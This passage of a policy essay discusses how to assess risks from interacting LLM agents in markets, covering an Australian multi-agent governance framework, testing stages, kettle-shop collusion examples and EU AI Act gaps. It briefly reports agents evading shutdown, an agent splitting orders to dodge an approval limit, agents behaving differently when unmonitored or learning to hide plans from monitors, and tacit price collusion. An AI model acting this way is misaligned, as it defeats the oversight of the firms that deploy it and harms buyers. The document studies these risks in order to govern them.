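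Hedge funds' positions had also changed. The SWES used balance sheets from October 2023, when the funds were lending more cash through gilt repo than they borrowed, but by late 2024 they were large net borrowers. An exercise can therefore go out of date even if every participant answered accurately, and AI agents could change their positions far more quickly than hedge funds did.

The Bank could give language-model portfolio managers the SWES scenario and compare their responses with those of the 50 firms, much as Hansen and Lee compared agents with finance professionals. If the agents sold sooner, or more of them sold the same bonds, officials would learn where replacing people might make a crisis worse. Matching responses would be harder to interpret, because the Bank has published its findings and the models may have been trained on them. Both the firms and the agents might also behave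 differently in a real crisis.

Central banks could make their simulations easier to judge by recording predictions in advance. The researchers who simulated Nasdaq's switch to prices in cents did this. A useful prediction for Logos would specify which kinds of agent will sell first, which markets will run short of buyers, and what outcome would show the prediction was wrong. To check it, regulators would need trading records that identify AI agents.

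## The Australian framework of 2026: assessment by who governs the agents

The Bank of England can ask financial firms to take part in a market-wide test, but most markets where software agents might trade have no authority that can do the same. It therefore makes sense to ask who controls the agents before deciding what to assess. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, starts with that question.

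### Three tiers of governance

The framework sorts systems of LLM agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. A firm's tier depends on where it chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Failures that first appear there | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Misunderstandings between agents, errors that spread | That organisation |
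| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared agreement or a platform's rules | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, overuse of shared resources, sudden mass reactions | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules and systems |
| Open environments | Nobody governs all the agents, though some may follow voluntary standards | Fake identities, agents that capture shared infrastructure or evade shutdown | Each organisation for its own agents, and otherwise only collective action |

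Failures carry over from each tier to the next. For each failure, the framework lists risk factors, which are conditions that make it more likely, and controls that could prevent it or limit the damage.

Under singular governance, agents mostly fail by working badly together. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. One risk factor was that nobody checked the agents' shared beliefs against an outside source. Recording who created each file, and on what evidence, would have been a useful control. Mixing models is only a partial remedy, since these agents already came from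 different companies.

Federated governance adds conflicts of interest and limits what each firm can see or undo. Suppose a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. If the agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, it may still agree to pay more than $10,000, and the company can't cancel the deal on its own. The company could make its agent check the limit again before committing, the participants' agreement could define what counts as a commitment, and the marketplace could build in a cooling-off period.

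In open environments, a firm may not know who controls the agent it is dealing with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. A seller in a market could also pose as many independent competitors. A firm can respond by giving its agent few powers and treating every other agent as untrustworthy. Alternatively, its agent can deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, which the framework calls polycentric governance. This approach depends on identity and reputation systems that mostly do not exist yet.

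Firms can easily misjudge their tier. A firm may control every part of a customer-service system designed for people, but it no longer controls every agent involved once a customer uses their own agent to contact it.

### Testing agents inside one organisation

An earlier guide from the same institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covers only singular governance and deliberately leaves out competitive markets. It describes six ways a group of agents can fail even if each agent seems safe.

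| Failure mode | What happens | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on another agent's mistake | Insert one wrong figure and track the total cost |
| Communication failures | Agents interpret a message differently | Count how often they ask about ambiguous terms |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models miss the same thing | Give them all the same unfamiliar cases and compare answers |
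| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce a mistaken consensus | Show them wrong answers from other agents and count how many abandon a right one |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | Have each agent predict the others' next actions |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | Agents pursuing their own targets harm the whole | Run them for many rounds and compare the result with the best achievable one |

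Agents with mixed motives can make one company resemble a market. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in inventory. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts. The retailer can solve this by changing the agents' targets, whereas two rival shops have no common owner who could change theirs.

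Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, so that early failures do little damage:

1. **Simulation.** Agents face simplified problems that require them to coordinate or make trade-offs.
2. **Sandbox.** They work under realistic conditions but cannot affect anything outside the test.
3. **Pilot.** They do real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and closer human supervision.
4. **Full deployment.** The organisation keeps monitoring for known failures and looking for new ones.

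If a later stage contradicts an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once people supervise less. A pilot in a market could also be too short. A three-month trial of pricing software at a German petrol station, for example, would probably have ended long before margins began to rise.

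Reid and colleagues also suggest a safety factor for estimating real failure rates. The assessor multiplies p, the proportion of simulations in which a failure occurs, by a number n, which is larger when the simulation is less realistic. With p = 2% and n = 5, the estimate is 10%. However, if no failure occurs, the estimate is zero no matter how unrealistic the simulation is. Assessors could instead start from the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the results. After 300 independent runs without a failure, that rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, so a safety factor of 5 gives an estimate of 5%. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues rely more on red-teaming than on repeating ordinary runs.

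### Pricing agents and automated bidders

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives several examples of markets under federated governance. On Amazon's marketplace, retailers' pricing software can respond to competitors many times a day. Tesla's Autobidder bids on behalf of a large battery in the South Australian electricity market. Software from Meta and Google sets advertisers' bids and divides their budgets. In each case, rivals compete under rules that somebody else has set.

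Suppose the two kettle shops sell on the same marketplace, and its terms ban price collusion. The framework's controls would then divide the assessment as follows.

| Who assesses | What they look for | Data they need |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop | Plans to follow a rival's price increases, and changes in behaviour when the agent is told that nobody is monitoring it | The agent's messages, reasoning records, prices and test results |
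| The marketplace | Prices that rise together | Every seller's prices, plus monitoring data that the shops must share |
| The shops and marketplace together | Prices that climb when the agents compete for many rounds | Records from a shared test market where the shops run their agents |

The shops' own checks are the least reliable because the shops profit from collusion. Under the framework, the marketplace would therefore have to make these checks compulsory. Even an honest shop might miss the problem, since an agent's written reasoning does not always match what it does. If developers train agents to avoid being flagged, the agents may learn to hide their plans.

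The marketplace can compare both shops' prices, but matching increases don't necessarily mean collusion. If the cost of a kettle rises from €10 to €13, the competitive price at both shops rises from €20 to €22. And once colluding shops reach €25, their prices stop moving, so a monitor that checks only for joint increases would no longer detect the collusion. To tell whether €25 is too high, the marketplace would need something like Hartline and colleagues' regret audit.

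The framework suggests automatically suspending agents that appear to collude. If the shops could not sell without their agents, suspending them would leave buyers with no kettles. It might be better to require a person to set prices while the marketplace investigates.

The marketplace may also have little reason to pay for any of this. With a 10% commission, it earns €80 a day when both shops charge €20 and €75 when they charge €25. Stopping the collusion would earn it only €5 more a day, while buyers would gain €175 a day.

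An electricity market is easier to monitor in one way, because the operator must collect bids from all the competing generators to run the market. But the agents share physical equipment as well as prices. Each agent's use of a transmission line may be reasonable while their combined use exceeds the line's capacity, so the assessor needs grid data as well as the bids.

Advertising is harder to classify. If a company runs an auction and also supplies the software that bids for competing advertisers, it controls every agent, as under singular governance. But the agents represent rivals, as under federated governance, so sorting by control alone would hide the conflict of interest. RealPage was in a similar position between competing landlords. The framework treats a platform that introduces its own agents as another participant. This understates the platform's power, because the platform also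 writes the rules and may see every rival's bids.

### What the EU AI Act leaves between its units

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by product and role rather than by who governs an interaction. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The law firm Cooley lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors among those the Act covers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers as developers and deployers as users.

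| Unit | Who has the duty | Main duties | What they can miss in a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Its provider | Documentation and, for the most capable models, assessment of systemic risks | How rival firms' agents interact |
| High-risk AI system | Its provider | Risk management, testing and monitoring after sale | Most pricing and trading agents, which do not count as high-risk |
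| Use of a high-risk system | Its deployer | Following instructions, human oversight and monitoring | What rivals' agents are doing |

Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in some regulated products follow in 2028. The amendment's new prohibitions took effect this week, but they concern AI-generated sexual images, according to Slovenia's regulator AKOS, and do not concern markets.

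The high-risk list includes software that prices life and health insurance for individuals, but not software that prices kettles or petrol, or agents that trade shares. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, where relevant, to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems. A similar duty for pricing agents would be useful, but a provider would struggle to meet it without data from its competitors' customers.

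Tacit collusion is the clearest market harm that none of these units covers. Each kettle shop deploys a system that is not high-risk, and the model inside it may work as its provider intended. EU competition law prohibits agreements and other forms of coordination between rivals, but the shops have never communicated.

The gap is smaller for correlated trading, because EU trading firms must already test and limit their algorithms, and the provider of a very capable model may have to consider systemic risks. But no trading firm or model provider sees all the trades.

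The AI Act also has no specific role for the operator of a market where other people's agents interact. How a marketplace delivers offers can push sellers to compete on speed instead of price. But the marketplace is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agents, so the Act's duties for those agents do not apply to it, though other laws may.

### When a hazard reaches further than anyone's authority

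Drawing the boundary around what somebody can control follows Leveson's advice and means that somebody is responsible for any problem an assessor finds. It works less well when the hazard extends beyond that boundary and nobody has authority over the part outside it.

This can happen even when one organisation governs all its agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of financial analysis agents that share a model, make the same wrong trades and destabilise part of a market. A firm can change its own agents, but it can't control how other traders respond. They also point out that cautious governance can concentrate risk. An organisation that uses one model for all its agents makes them easier to test and control, but exposes them all to the same flaw. If its competitors choose the same model for the same reason, the market may become more fragile even as each firm gains tighter control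 of its own agents.

Authority can also be divided between platforms. Suppose one kettle shop sells only on marketplace A and the other only on marketplace B, but each shop's agent reads the other's public price. Prices climb to €25 as before. Each marketplace sees only one shop raising its price by a euro at a time, so it has no evidence of matching increases, and it cannot suspend the shop on the other marketplace. Each agent operates under strict rules, but the two share no governance, so the framework defines their environment as open.

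*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges a similar problem with stopping a failure that spreads across platforms. No single operator could halt it, and no standards body had brought the operators together to plan a response. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted other companies' business. The framework leaves such questions to lawyers and regulators.

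The framework also does not examine market failures as such, or cases in which people break rules they have agreed to, though both are central to markets. A shop that chose an agent because it was good at keeping prices high would fall outside the analysis, even if the agent behaved just like one that had learned to keep prices high without its owner's knowledge.

In the framework's defence, it does not claim that hazards stop where control does. The Australian government's summary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as a map of who can act on each risk and where nobody currently can. This helps a government decide where to intervene. An assessment that identifies a danger is also of little use if it gives nobody the means to reduce it.

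The danger is that assessors will use the tiers to decide where to stop looking. If marketplaces A and B each study only what they control, nobody collects the evidence that would justify giving a competition authority access to both sets of prices. Without that evidence, the authority is less likely to get access.

It would be safer to trace the hazard before marking the limits of authority. In the kettle example, an assessor would start with everyone whose price affects either shop's price, which includes both shops wherever they sell. The assessor would then note who has the relevant data and who can change what. Each shop can alter its own agent, and each marketplace can set rules for its own sellers, but nobody can compare the two shops' prices over time and act on the result. Someone needs to be given that task, and a competition authority is the obvious candidate.

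Germany's compulsory reporting of petrol prices already works similarly. Extending it to online shops would be much harder because they sell far more products, so an authority might reasonably limit it to markets where a few sellers use pricing agents. The authority would still need help from abroad if one of the shops was in another country.
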